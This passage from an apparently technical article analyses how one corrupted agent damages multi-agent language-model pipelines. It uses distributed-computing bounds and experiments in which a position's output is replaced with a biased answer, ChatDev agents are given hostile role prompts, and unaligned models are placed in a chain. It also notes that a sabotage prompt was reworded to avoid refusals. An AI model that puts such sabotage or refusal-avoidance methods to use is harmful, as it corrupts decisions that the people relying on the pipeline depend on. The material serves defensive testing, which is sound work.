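The first term covers the case where the honest holder passes the baton to another honest agent. The second covers the case where the holder passes it to a cheater, which then eliminates an honest agent. With two cheaters among A2 to A5, f(2, 2) is 3/4, compared with 1/2 if the cheaters played fairly.

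Dodis describes another election, due to Ben-Or and Linial. A1 picks one of the other four agents at random. That agent names A1 as leader with probability 1/5 and otherwise names one of the remaining three at random. No agent can name itself, so a single cheater can't raise its own chance of leading above 1/5, whatever its position.

The table compares the rules for one corrupted agent out of five that wants a particular result.

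| Rule | Corrupted agent | Chance of the result it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or, bits added in turn | A5 | 100% |
| | A1 to A4 | 50% |
| Majority of independent votes | Any | 69% |
| Baton passing, leader flips the coin | A1 | 50% |
| | A2 to A5 | 62.5% |
| Ben-Or and Linial's election, leader flips the coin | Any | 60% |
| Minimum for any rule without secret messages | At least one agent | 57.4% |

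Exclusive-or and both elections each give the cheater 60% on average over the five positions. They differ only in how evenly they spread the cheater's influence across those positions, which matters if the attacker can choose the position. Majority voting also spreads the influence evenly, but the average is higher.

In the invoice chain, the leader would be the agent whose verdict the payment system carries out. If the company trusts its own scheduler, the scheduler can pick this agent at random without an election. An election is useful when the agents belong to different firms that share no trusted scheduler. A cheater that cannot make itself leader can still influence which honest agent is elected. That matters for invoices if one honest agent is easier to fool than the rest, although it makes no difference to a coin flip.

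In a large group of n agents flipping a coin, majority voting withstands about √n cheaters and baton passing withstands about n/log n. Alon and Naor (2002) proved in *Coin-flipping games immune against linear-sized coalitions* that some protocols withstand cheating by a fixed share of all agents. No protocol can withstand cheating by half of them. With only two agents and no cryptography, one agent can always force at least one of the two results.

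Withstanding a fixed share of corrupted agents also takes several rounds. *Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping, Leader Election, and Random Selection* (Chattopadhyay, Ringach and colleagues, 2025) proves that if each agent sends one bit per round, it takes at least log* n rounds, give or take a constant. Here log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to reach 1, which is only 4 for 65,536 agents. Because the constants are unspecified, we can learn little from such results about a pipeline of five agents.

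### Why a ring cannot tolerate a traitor without signatures

The agents in most pipelines need to agree on an answer rather than a random bit. In Byzantine agreement, every honest agent must end with the same answer, and if all honest agents start with the same answer, they must keep it. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues, 2024) calls the second condition strong unanimity. Without signatures or other cryptographic preparation, agreement despite f traitors needs more than 3f agents, so five are enough for one traitor.

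The network must also have a connectivity of at least 2f + 1, where connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal cuts the network into separate parts. Danny Dolev showed this in the early 1980s, and Fischer, Lynch and Merritt later gave a short proof. With this connectivity, any two agents without a direct link have 2f + 1 paths between them that share no relay. If f traitors spoil one path each, f + 1 true copies of a message still arrive and outnumber the false ones.

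A chain has a connectivity of 1 and a ring has 2, but tolerating one traitor requires 3. Even if messages can travel both ways around the ring, A1 can reach A3 only through A2 or through A5 and A4. If the two copies of a message differ, A3 cannot tell which path to believe.

Fischer, Lynch and Merritt's argument shows that no protocol works on a ring of five with one traitor. Suppose one did. We could then build a ring of ten from two copies of the agents, A1 to A5 followed by B1 to B5, with each agent running its usual program. The A agents start with "reject" and the B agents with "pay".

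- A1 to A4 cannot distinguish this from a ring of five in which A5 is a traitor that imitates the other six agents. All four started with "reject", so they must end with it.
- By the same reasoning, B1 to B4 must end with "pay".
- A4, A5, B1 and B2 cannot distinguish it from a ring of five with a traitor in third place, so they must agree with one another. But A4 has ended with "reject" and B2 with "pay".

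The contradiction means no such protocol exists. A connectivity of 3 requires each agent to have at least three neighbors, so five agents need at least eight two-way links instead of the ring's five. Some recent protocols for language models, discussed later, set similar conditions on the graph.

### What signatures change

A digital signature lets anyone check which agent wrote a message and that nobody has changed it since. The traitor in the proof can no longer imitate the other agents, because it cannot forge their signatures. If messages arrive within a known time, signatures allow strong unanimity as long as fewer than half of the agents are corrupted, according to Constantinescu and colleagues. The honest agents must still be able to reach one another. A two-way ring meets this condition with one traitor, because removing one agent leaves a connected line.

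In a one-way chain or ring, a corrupted A3 can still drop A2's signed verdict but cannot alter it unnoticed. If A4 expects signed verdicts from A1, A2 and A3, it will notice that A2's is missing, but it cannot tell whether A2 never answered or A3 deleted the answer. The company could refuse to pay unless all signatures are present, but then any one agent can block a payment.

For this protection to work, the signature must cover the invoice number, or A3 could reuse A2's verdict on another invoice. The agents must also pass on the original wording, because a signature on A2's text does not authenticate A3's summary of it. The surrounding software should hold the signing key and sign only the agent's actual output for the current case.

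Some signature-based agreement protocols tolerate any number of corrupted agents, but they guarantee less. Weak validity, as Constantinescu and colleagues call it, requires the agents to keep a shared starting answer only if all of them are honest. If one of five agents is corrupted, the other four could all start with "reject" and still agree on "pay" without violating the condition. A builder should check which validity condition a protocol meets before relying on a claim that it "tolerates any number of faults".

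### Leader election on a ring

In a simple election, each of n agents announces a random number from 1 to n, and the remainder of the sum after division by n identifies the leader. In *Fair Leader Election for Rational Agents in Asynchronous Rings and Networks*, Yifrach and Mansour (2018) point out that if messages may arrive at any time, one agent can control the result by waiting for all the other numbers before picking its own, as A5 did with exclusive-or.

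Abraham, Dolev and Halpern found a remedy for one-way rings. Each agent sends its own number first and holds back every number it receives until the next one arrives. Its own number is therefore already travelling around the ring by the time it learns the others. If its number comes back changed, the agent aborts the election. The delay replaces the cryptographic commitment, and a single cheater gains nothing, whatever its position in the ring.

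The protocol assumes that every agent prefers any leader to a failed election, so the threat of an abort deters cheating. That assumption fits an attacker who needs the pipeline to finish so that a forged invoice gets paid, but not a saboteur who wants to stop the company's payments, since an abort would help them do so.

If several agents collude, the damage depends on how they are spaced. Yifrach and Mansour show that the protocol withstands any group smaller than half the ring only if the colluders sit next to one another. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern had claimed that it does so wherever they sit. In a ring of n = 1,000 agents, up to 499 adjacent colluders gain nothing, but about 20 carefully spaced ones (2 × ∛n) can choose the leader. If the colluders are placed at random, a group on the order of √(n log n) is enough.

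The spaced colluders succeed by not contributing numbers of their own. Fewer messages then have to travel around the ring, so each colluder learns the other numbers while it still has messages left to send. It uses those remaining messages to steer the honest agents between it and the next colluder. The attack works only if there are few honest agents between neighboring colluders. Yifrach and Mansour's improved protocol keeps the agents more closely in step and withstands any group of colluders up to a size on the order of √n.

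They also show that no fair election on a tree-shaped network can withstand even one cheater if messages can take any length of time. A chain is such a network, even if its agents can send messages in both directions. Connecting the last agent to the first makes a fair election possible against one cheater, but agreement still requires signatures.

### Which assumptions fail for language models

In these proofs, honest agents can rely only on one another's messages, but language models can also judge what they read. If all five agents can open the invoice, they may reach the right verdict separately, and A4 can reject a bad argument even when A3 has signed it. The impossibility result for rings then matters mainly for facts that only one agent has seen, such as A1's record of a call to the supplier. As in the relay model, the other agents' judgment does not protect against a corrupted last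 writer.

The calculations for voting also assume that the agents vote independently, but copies of one model do not. Suppose each agent judges 80% of invoices correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority of five is right in 94% of cases, or 82% if one of the five is corrupted and always votes for the wrong answer. If the honest agents always err together, the majority is right in 80% of cases with or without the corrupted agent. The corrupted agent then does no harm, but only because voting was already no better than using a single agent. An attacker could also succeed without corrupting any agent, by finding an invoice that they all misjudge.

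Honest agents in the proofs also follow the protocol no matter what they hear, but a persuasive message can make a language model deviate from it. Dodis similarly distinguishes adversaries that choose their victims before the protocol starts from those that choose during it. Electing a leader is useless against the second kind, because the attacker can wait for the result and corrupt the winner. A corrupted agent that can talk others into supporting it has some of the same power. A majority vote among five agents withstands two bad votes, so a corrupted agent can decide the result by persuading two honest ones.

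## Measuring the damage at each position

Neither arithmetic nor proofs can tell a builder how often honest agents will give in to a persuasive message. That depends on the models and the task, and finding out takes an experiment:

1. Run the pipeline without interference on a fixed set of cases and record every agent's output.
2. Pick one position and run the same cases with the same seeds, the numbers that start the models' random choices. This time, replace the chosen agent's output with a prepared bad one.
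3. Let all the later agents respond normally.
4. Compare the final results and the intermediate outputs with those of the clean run.
5. Do this for every position, and repeat the whole test several times, clean runs included.

In the invoice chain, the prepared output could be "pay", with the reason that all amounts match the purchase order. It should be the same at every position, so that only the position varies. Replacing A3's output cannot affect A1 or A2, so the tester can reuse their clean outputs and rerun only A4 and A5. Testing A1 to A4 takes ten model calls per invoice, on top of the five for the clean run. Testing A5 takes no further calls, because the prepared output is the chain's result.

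If agents speak more than once, the tester can replace one of an agent's messages or all of them. Only replacing all of them simulates a corrupted agent.

### Five networks and three tasks

Chataigner and colleagues ran this kind of test on five networks, each with five agents: the chain, the ring, the fully connected network, a mesh in which each agent reads only three of the others, and a star. In the star, a central agent answers first, four outer agents read its answer and give their own, and the central agent then reads theirs and decides.

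The agents predicted from a short profile whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, or whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. Each task had 1,000 cases, 250 for every combination of gender and correct answer. The models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Gemma-4-12B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Qwen3-8B also ran in thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Every setting had five runs.

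The prepared answer was always "true" for a man and "false" for a woman, and the reason given was a crude stereotype, for example that women are known not to earn that much. Because of how the cases were balanced, this answer was correct exactly half the time. The experiment therefore simulates an attacker who wants to spread a prejudice, and an attacker who is wrong every time could well do more harm.

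### Decision divergence, bias adoption and system divergence

Let r be an agent's decision on a case in the clean run, r′ its decision after the replacement, and b the prepared answer. The decision divergence (DD) of an agent is the share of cases in which its decision changes:

DD = (number of cases with r′ ≠ r) / (number of all cases)

Bias adoption (BA) takes the direction of the change into account. It is the share of cases that move toward the prepared answer minus the share that move away from it:

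BA = (cases with r ≠ b and r′ = b, minus cases with r = b and r′ ≠ b) / (number of all cases)

Bias adoption is the share of decisions that match the prepared answer after the replacement, minus the share that matched it before. If the tester injects "pay" and looks only at forged invoices, A5's bias adoption is the increase in the attack success rate.

Total decision divergence is the average of DD over all agents that act after the replacement, and total bias adoption is the same average for BA. If an agent acts more than once, both measures first average over its turns. System decision divergence (SDD) is the share of cases in which the pipeline's final result changes.

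The tester could replace A3's output with "pay" on ten invoices and compare the decisions of A4 and A5 with their decisions in the clean run.

| | A4 | A5 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed from "reject" to "pay" | 3 | 2 |
| Changed from "pay" to "reject" | 1 | 0 |
| Decision divergence | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Bias adoption | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Total decision divergence is 0.3, the average of 0.4 and 0.2, and total bias adoption is 0.2. A5's verdict is the pipeline's result, so system decision divergence is 0.2.

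### Results for the chain

In the chain, replacing a later agent's answer generally changed more of the decisions that followed. With Gemma-4-26B-A4B, total decision divergence was 0.17 when Chataigner and colleagues replaced A1's answer and 0.30 when they replaced A4's. The increase depended on the task. Divergence rose from 0.19 to 0.40 for reoffending and from 0.22 to 0.38 for hospital readmission, but the overall averages imply that it was close to 0.1 at both positions for income.

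These figures do not measure the attacker's success. Bias adoption for this model was clearly negative in the chain, meaning that more decisions moved away from the prepared answer than toward it. That would satisfy an attacker who only wanted to disrupt decisions, but not one who wanted the prejudiced outcome. An attacker who had run the same test could try arguing for the opposite answer.

Of the models, Qwen3-8B most clearly followed the prepared answer, but the effect of a replacement on the next agent varied. Replacing A1 changed about 25% of A2's decisions, while replacing A2 changed 32% of A3's. If the retention rate were constant, the two figures would be the same, provided that the prepared answer contradicted A1's and A2's honest answers equally often. It is worth recording how often it does, because when the prepared and honest verdicts match, only the reason changes, and these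 cases make retention look lower than it is.

The ranking of models also changed with the task. On the income task, Gemma-4-12B showed more divergence in the chain and ring than Qwen3-8B (0.19 to 0.27, compared with 0.09 to 0.15). On the other two tasks, Qwen3-8B was more sensitive. A builder should therefore run the test on the pipeline's own task and model, since published figures for another task may rank the models differently.

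### Results for the ring

In the ring with Qwen3-8B, replacing A5's answer changed about 14% of A1's final decisions, while replacing A4's answer changed 28%, although A5 sends its answer directly to A1 and A4 does not. The relay model predicts the opposite. With both Gemma models, replacing A5's answer also had less effect than replacing A4's on all three tasks.

Chataigner and colleagues raise the possibility that A1 can recognize and reject the crude stereotype when it comes directly from A5, but is less likely to detect it when A4 is the source, because A5 has already rephrased the bias. They add that the effect may depend on how openly the bias is stated.

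One reason to doubt this explanation is that A5 in the chain also reads the crude version directly when A4 is replaced, yet replacing A4 was generally the most damaging. Unlike A5 in the chain, A1 in the ring has already given an honest answer before the attack. Perhaps a model resists only when the stereotype is obvious and it has an earlier answer to return to. Even then, recognizing the bias did not always prevent harm. The researchers read A1's justifications in 57 cases with A5 replaced and found that A1 often rejected reasoning based on gender but still changed its decision, dismissing evidence it had earlier found sufficient. Giving A5 a reworded version of the prepared answer would test the explanation directly and would take little effort.

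A1's final decision in the ring changed less often than A5's decision in the chain, for every replaced position and every model. This fits the relay model, in which an extra honest turn weakens the attack. The result doesn't show that the ring is safer against a corrupted A1, because A1 always gave its last answer honestly.

### Results for the star, the mesh and the fully connected network

In the star, the central agent had nearly all the influence. With Qwen3-8B, replacing the central agent's first answer changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions and 22% of the central agent's own final decisions. Replacing one, two or three outer agents changed almost nothing, and replacing all four changed about 13.5% of final decisions. For Qwen3-8B in thinking mode and both Qwen3.5 models, the effect grew more steadily with the number of outer agents replaced.

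Every agent in the fully connected network has the same view and acts at the same time, so position means little, and Chataigner and colleagues varied the number of replaced agents instead. Divergence stayed low when up to three of the five agents were replaced for one round. With four replaced, it reached 0.12 for Qwen3-8B, and 0.10 in the mesh. The majority vote reduced the effect on the final results. In the mesh with four agents replaced in the second round, 10% of the agents' later decisions changed but only 5% of the final results did.

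These low figures can understate the risk, because the replaced agents voted honestly at the end. Four agents that stayed corrupted would win every vote, and even one would keep its vote and could repeat its argument in each round. The results show how well these networks recover from false messages in one round, which is weaker than resistance to a corrupted agent.

### Random variation between clean runs

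Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and a parameter called temperature controls how random the choice is. These experiments used a temperature of 1.0, so two runs differ even without an attack.

Removing one agent at a time and measuring the change in accuracy can mislead. The *CausalOdyssey* (2026) pipeline ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. Its developers reran it on 624 patients, removing one late agent each time. These agents acted after the ranking was complete, so they could not have changed it. The share of patients with the right diagnosis in first place still moved by up to 2.40 percentage points, which could easily be mistaken for harm done by one of the agents.

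Using the same seeds has limited benefit. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed fixes the random choices but not the arithmetic behind them. Servers process several requests in one batch, and the makeup of the batch can slightly alter the computed probabilities. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these differences can significantly affect the generated text when the temperature is above zero. Also, once an agent's input has changed, the same random numbers no longer produce comparable text.

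Chataigner and colleagues accounted for ordinary variation between runs by comparing clean runs with one another. Their reference was the average divergence over the ten pairs formed by five clean runs, measured for the same agents and turns as in the attack. It was negligible for the Gemma models and for Qwen3-8B without thinking. For Qwen3-8B with thinking, the reference in the chain was 0.13 for income and 0.22 for readmission. For Qwen3.5-9B, the divergence under attack stayed within the range of its clean runs, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of position.

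Matching the reference to the position matters because variation can build up. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that runs of an agent diverge early and grow further apart as the task goes on.

Subtracting the reference from the measured divergence is only a rough correction. Suppose the chain pays a particular forged invoice in 10% of clean runs and 40% of attacked runs, and that the runs are independent.

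| Comparison | Calculation | Share of pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Two clean runs | 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 18% |
| A clean run and an attacked run | 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 | 42% |

The difference between the two is 24 points, although the attack raised the chance of payment by 30 points. Bias adoption gives the correct figure on average (0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.30) because random changes in the two directions cancel out. So bias adoption is the better measure for noisy models when the attacker wants a specific outcome. If the attacker only wants disorder, the tester needs divergence and must accept the rougher correction.

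Repeated runs also show where the variation comes from. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) put 739 questions through a deployed question-answering system ten times each and traced each difference between runs to the step where it first arose. A tester who records the intermediate outputs can do the same for a chain. Ten runs can easily miss rare failures, as the study points out. If a chain pays a fraudulent invoice in one run out of a hundred on average, ten runs will usually show no failure, but an attacker who can submit the invoice a hundred times has a 63% chance of being paid at least once.

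### Comparing two positions

With 100 forged invoices, a measured attack success rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. If the tester treats the results from two positions as separate samples, a difference of 10 points between them could therefore be due to chance. But both results come from the same invoices, so the tester can compare them invoice by invoice.

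Suppose the chain pays 30 forged invoices with A4 replaced and 20 with A3 replaced, and 18 invoices are paid in both cases. Then 12 got through only with A4 replaced and 2 only with A3 replaced. If the two positions were equally dangerous, each of these 14 invoices would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen only 1.3% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which McAllister and colleagues used to compare honest and sabotaged runs, counting the problems that the attack broke and those that it accidentally fixed. They also corrected for the number of comparisons, which a test of five positions should do as well, since it involves ten pairs.

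Chataigner and colleagues calculated their error intervals across the five runs, so the intervals reflect the randomness of the models but not the uncertainty from the choice of the 1,000 cases. They also discarded the whole case if any model's answer was unreadable. This affected at most 0.19% of cases and can't have changed the results much, but a test of sabotage should count unreadable output as a failure, because it may be what the attacker wants.

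### Changes that cancel out

Equal opportunity difference, the main fairness measure in the study, compares how often the system correctly answers "true" for men and for women. If an attack lowers both rates equally, or if its effects within each group cancel out, the measure hardly changes even when many decisions do. This explains the earlier Gemma-4-12B result, in which many final decisions flipped but fairness barely changed. For Qwen3-8B, which followed the stereotype, the measure changed by up to 0.70 in the chain and 0.61 in the ring.

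Accuracy has the same weakness, and the design of these experiments made it worse. The prepared answer was right half of the time, so it corrected some errors while causing others. A system with 60% accuracy would lose only 10 percentage points if it copied the prepared answer every time, so the fairly stable accuracy is not surprising.

Bias adoption is a net measure, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Gemma-4-12B had high divergence in the chain and ring but bias adoption near zero, so the replacement changed its decisions with little net shift in either direction. Reporting the changes in each direction separately would fix this, as would separating the results for forged and genuine invoices in the invoice chain.

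### The control with random content

An attack can change decisions because of the argument in the message or because the message is unusual. To separate the two causes, Chataigner and colleagues repeated the Qwen3-8B test with prepared answers unrelated to gender. Each answer contained an arbitrarily chosen decision, "true" in about half of the cases and "false" in the rest, and a reason that referred to education, criminal record or medical history.

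When agents received arbitrary answers instead of stereotyped ones, divergence was often higher, but bias adoption was close to zero. The researchers conclude that any inserted content can destabilize the model but that only biased content steers it. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because they measured adoption against the stereotyped answer, not the arbitrary answer the agents had received. An arbitrary answer agrees with the stereotype about half the time, so agents that copied every arbitrary answer would also show bias adoption near zero, as long as their clean decisions did not already lean toward the stereotype.

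The control does show that an inserted message pushes the model toward the stereotype only if the message contains it. To find out whether agents follow whatever they receive, a tester should measure how often they adopt the answer inserted in each case. In the invoice chain, a useful control would insert an honest verdict from another run of the same agent. Any remaining change would then come from the replacement procedure or from chance.

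### Averages over different agents

Total decision divergence is an average over A2, A3, A4 and A5 when A1 is corrupted, but it covers only A5 when A4 is corrupted. The two figures therefore describe different groups of agents at different distances from the attack. The relay model with w = 0.7 shows how much this affects the comparison.

| Replaced agent | Agents in the average | Average change in later agents | Change in the final answer |
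|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A2 to A5 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| A2 | A3 to A5 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| A3 | A4 and A5 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| A4 | A5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A4 is 1.6 times as dangerous as A1 when judged by the average over agents, but 2.9 times as dangerous when judged by the final answer. For Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the score of 0.30 with A4 replaced measures a change in final decisions, while the 0.17 for A1 also includes A2, which reads the prepared answer directly. Since divergence generally fell along the chain, and fell faster in the Gemma models, the gap between the two positions was probably wider at the final decision than these figures suggest. System decision divergence and the attack success rate are therefore better for ranking positions by the damage they do to the result, while averages over agents are more useful for finding where an attack fades.

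### The missing last position

Chataigner and colleagues left out the final decision in the chain and in the other networks, so the danger from the central agent's second answer in the star and A1's second answer in the ring is also unknown. Their finding that divergence rises toward the end of the chain applies only to A1 through A4.

When the pipeline's output is a plain verdict, the missing figure for the last agent, A5, can be calculated without an experiment. The damage is the share of clean results that differ from the one the attacker wants. In this study, accuracy would be exactly 50% if A5 always gave the prepared answer. Measuring the damage takes more work when the output is a document or a program, because the tester has to judge how bad the substituted version is and whether anyone would accept it. Corrupting the last agent does not always do the most damage. Chen and colleagues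 compromised the last agent in their chain and found that compromising the first did more.

### Replacing outputs or giving an agent a hostile prompt

A tester can also prompt one agent to cheat instead of altering its outputs. This is closer to a real attack, since the agent can adapt its message to the case. But the measured damage then also depends on whether the model follows the prompt, which has nothing to do with position.

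A model told to act as the corrupted agent may refuse. McAllister and colleagues found that automatically written prompts with titles such as "Vicious Agent" often triggered refusals, so they wrote a milder one that presented the sabotage as a test of the other agents. Small models may also follow the instruction badly, and in one of McAllister and colleagues' settings the hostile prompt even raised the score. Huang and colleagues found that agents told to make only stealthy errors sometimes made none.

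If a hostile agent produces a bad output in 60% of cases and half of those outputs survive to the end, the attack success rate is 30%. The tester should record both the 60% and the survival rate, because a low success rate can mean either that the pipeline is robust or that the hostile agent was weak. A stronger model in the same role could raise the success rate from 30% to 50% without any change to the pipeline.

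Replaced outputs avoid this problem and make positions comparable, but they don't give an upper limit on the damage. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a game where agents try to agree on a number, an insider following a fixed rule did more damage than a prompted one, and an insider trained for the purpose did the most. It is therefore sensible to rank all positions with replaced outputs first, then try stronger attackers, starting with the positions where replaced outputs did the most damage.

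### From results by position to a worst case and an average

Suppose the company tests its chain on 50 forged invoices, and the clean chain pays 5 of them. The company then replaces one agent at a time with a corrupted version and counts how many more forged invoices the chain pays.

| Replaced agent | Additional forged invoices paid | Damage in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 12 |
| A2 | 8 | 16 |
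| A3 | 13 | 26 |
| A4 | 20 | 40 |
| A5 | 45 | 90 |

The worst case is 90 points and the plain average is 36.8. If the tester had left out A5, as the published experiment did, the worst case would have been 40 points and the average 23.5. If A1 handles the outside documents and is the corrupted agent in 60% of attacks, and each of the others is corrupted in 10%, the expected damage is 0.6 × 12 + 0.1 × (16 + 26 + 40 + 90), or 24.4 points.

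Damage can be unevenly distributed, which an average doesn't show. When Li and colleagues corrupted one communication channel at a time, the most damaging fifth of the channels accounted on average for more than half of successful attacks.

A stricter worst case lets the attacker pick a different position for every invoice. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) made each agent the adversary once and counted an attack as successful if at least one of them brought about the harmful action. In the invoice example, A4 alone gets 20 additional forgeries paid. If A1, A2 and A3 together get four others paid that A4 cannot, an attacker who can choose among A1 to A4 for each invoice gets 24 paid, or 48 points. This measure applies to an attacker who has access to several agents but uses only one at a time. An attacker who must choose a single position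 in advance can do no better than the largest figure in the table.

The largest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. If A1 to A4 each had a true attack success rate of 30%, and each was tested on 50 forged invoices with independent measurement errors, the highest of the four results would average about 37%. Retesting the position that looked worst on new invoices gives a fairer estimate of its damage. The other positions need the same retest if the company will use their ranking to decide which agents to spend money protecting first.

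## Why experiments disagree about the most dangerous position

Published advice on which position to protect first is contradictory. In the chain that Chataigner and colleagues tested, replacing a later agent's answer generally changed more of the decisions that followed. But two studies of harmful requests found that agents early in the sequence caused the most damage. In debates among honest agents, the first speaker often has more influence than the last, though in one study this advantage had faded by the end. Much of the conflict comes from differences between the systems, especially in what counts as damage and how the system turns the agents' answers into a result.

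### Harmful requests in ChatDev

In *Evil Geniuses*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of positions. They attacked ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents design, code, test and document software in that order. In each test, the attacker rewrote one agent's role prompt so that it would comply with a user's harmful request. The agents ran on GPT-3.5.

| Agent with the hostile prompt | System did not refuse | Answer was fully harmful |
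|---|---|---|
| Chief product officer | 80.56% | 20.83% |
| Chief executive officer | 75.00% | 16.67% |
| Chief technology officer | 68.06% | 18.06% |
| Programmer | 6.94% | 1.39% |
| Reviewer | 0% | 0% |

Attacks on a whole phase showed the same pattern. The system failed to refuse in 90.28% of cases when the attack targeted the design phase and 73.61% when it targeted coding, but never when it targeted testing or documentation.

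Tian and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that senior agents direct junior ones, so a senior agent's bad behavior spreads downward. The other is that an attack at the start of the sequence spreads through the later phases, while an attack at the end comes after most of the work is finished. Both explanations fit the data, because ChatDev's executives give the orders and also act early. The scoring may also have widened the gap. An attack counted as a failure if it had not succeeded within ten steps of conversation, and agents near the end of the sequence may have had few turns by then.

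### Harmful requests in a four-agent chain

The appendix on placement by Chen and colleagues is a better test because its roles are tasks rather than ranks in a company. A Solver answers the request, a Verifier looks for errors, a Corrector repairs them and a Decider issues the final answer. All four run on Qwen3-8B. The researchers replaced the model at one or more positions with its unaligned version, which rarely refuses. They ran the 159 harmful prompts of the HarmBench benchmark, and a classifier judged whether each final answer was harmful. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

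| Unaligned agents | Harmful answers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 17.61% |
| Solver | 68 | 42.77% |
| Verifier | 31 | 19.50% |
| Corrector | 33 | 20.75% |
| Decider | 30 | 18.87% |
| Verifier and Corrector | 35 | 22.01% |
| Verifier and Decider | 40 | 25.16% |
| Verifier, Corrector and Decider | 65 | 40.88% |
| All four | 87 | 54.72% |

An unaligned Solver added 40 harmful answers, while an unaligned Decider added only 2. Chen and colleagues ran each configuration once, so they decline to rank the Verifier, Corrector and Decider, or to rank the Solver alone against those three together. Their caution is justified because honest chains of two to seven agents had rates between 15.09% and 22.01%, and the rates for chains with a single unaligned Verifier, Corrector or Decider all fall within that range.

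The Solver's lead is too large to dismiss in the same way, and it also appeared with a smaller model and other chain lengths. An unaligned Solver raised the rate by 34.59 percentage points in a four-agent chain on the smaller Qwen3-4B. In chains of two, three, five, six and seven agents, the increase ranged from 14.47 points with two agents to 32.08 points with seven, although Chen and colleagues see no clear trend with length. In the relay model with a retention rate of 0.7, five additional handoffs would have cut the Solver's effect to about a sixth.

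The first position is not always the worst for harmful requests, however. Chen and colleagues also tested a hierarchy in which three Analyzers work on the request separately and a Synthesizer writes the final answer. The rate was 19.50% in the honest version, between 22.64% and 27.04% with one unaligned Analyzer, and 52.83% with an unaligned Synthesizer. The last agent was therefore the most damaging in this structure, while the first was the most damaging in the other structure, which used the same models and prompts.

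The Decider's low figure is also weak evidence about how much harm a hostile Decider could do. The unaligned model doesn't refuse, but it isn't trying to cause harm, and it is prompted to finish work that others have started. If the Solver refused and the next two agents left the refusal in place, a cooperative Decider has little reason to write the harmful answer. The Decider also sees the original request, so a hostile one could ignore the other agents and write the answer anyway. Working alone, the same unaligned model gave harmful answers to 72.96% of the prompts. A hostile Decider could presumably get close to that rate, well above the Solver's 42.77%, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

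### Honest agents that speak first or last

Debates pose a different problem because every agent reads the transcript and may speak several times. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) studied debates among three honest agents, two of them copies of a weaker model and one a stronger model. The agents answered multiple-choice questions in a fixed order for four rounds, and a majority vote over their last answers decided the result. The stronger agent spoke either before both weaker ones or after both. The study covered ten pairs of models and 798 questions from four benchmarks.

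To measure influence, Xu and colleagues first had each model answer every question alone. They then took the questions on which the two sides had disagreed and the debate had ended with one of their two answers, about 45% of the total. The stronger agent's influence is the share of these questions that ended with its answer.

| | Stronger agent first | Stronger agent last |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the stronger agent | 79.84% | 58.83% |
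| Accuracy of the debate | 68.78% | 66.43% |

On their own, the stronger models averaged 62.32% accuracy and the weaker ones 41.29%. Changing the order affected accuracy much less than influence, because it changed the winner on only about 9% of all questions (21% of 45%), and the weaker side was right on some of those.

The stronger model had more influence when placed first than when placed last in all 40 combinations of model pair and benchmark, but the gap ranged from 0.1 to 58.5 percentage points. It was widest when Gemini 2.5 Flash debated two copies of the smaller Flash-Lite on graduate-level questions, where Flash's influence fell from 80.49% in first place to 21.95% in last. The gap tended to be smaller when the stronger model had a larger lead in ability.

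In one debate from the study, the question was which criterion engineers use to select the dimensions of a machine key. When Gemini 2.5 Flash answered alone, it correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, two copies of Flash-Lite first chose the thickness of the key, and Flash immediately agreed with them without mentioning the answer it had given alone. All three agents kept the wrong answer to the end. As in an information cascade, two agreeing verdicts outweighed the third agent's judgment.

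### What carries over to a corrupted agent

Part of the stronger agent's disadvantage in last place comes from its willingness to agree, which a corrupted agent would not share. A further test by Xu and colleagues helps to estimate the size of this effect. They told the stronger agent, still speaking last, to challenge the others' reasoning and keep its answer unless it saw strong evidence against it. Its influence rose from 58.83% to 68.38%, which closed almost half of the gap. They did not give the same instruction to a stronger agent in first place, where it might also have raised influence, so the remaining gap for an agent that never yields is unknown.

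The comparison also confounds position with being outnumbered. A stronger agent in last place faces two agents that have already spoken and will often agree, because they are copies of one model. Xu and colleagues never put the stronger agent in the middle. Their result therefore doesn't show how the danger from a single corrupted agent changes from one position to the next.

Ability is another difference. The stronger agent usually had the better answer, which is easier to defend, whereas a corrupted agent has to defend a wrong one. But a corrupted agent can invent evidence, and any accuracy lost because of it is not offset by gains on other questions where its answer happens to be right.

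The behavior of the honest agents probably does carry over. An agent that reads someone else's answer before giving its own is easier to influence, and a corrupted first speaker can exploit this with every other agent in the debate. It still has only one of three votes, so it must persuade at least one other agent.

### A model that gives in before it has answered

A study of moral judgments provides more direct evidence about the listeners. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) had pairs of models decide who was to blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. In the round-robin version, the models took turns for up to four rounds and stopped as soon as they agreed. Nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round when Claude 3.7 Sonnet spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, but only 40% did when the order was reversed.

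The two models agreed in 66.1% of cases when they gave their first verdicts simultaneously. GPT-4.1 seems to have adopted many of Claude's verdicts that it would not have reached alone, while Claude agreed with GPT-4.1 less often after seeing its verdict than when they answered simultaneously. The advantage of going first therefore depends heavily on which model goes second.

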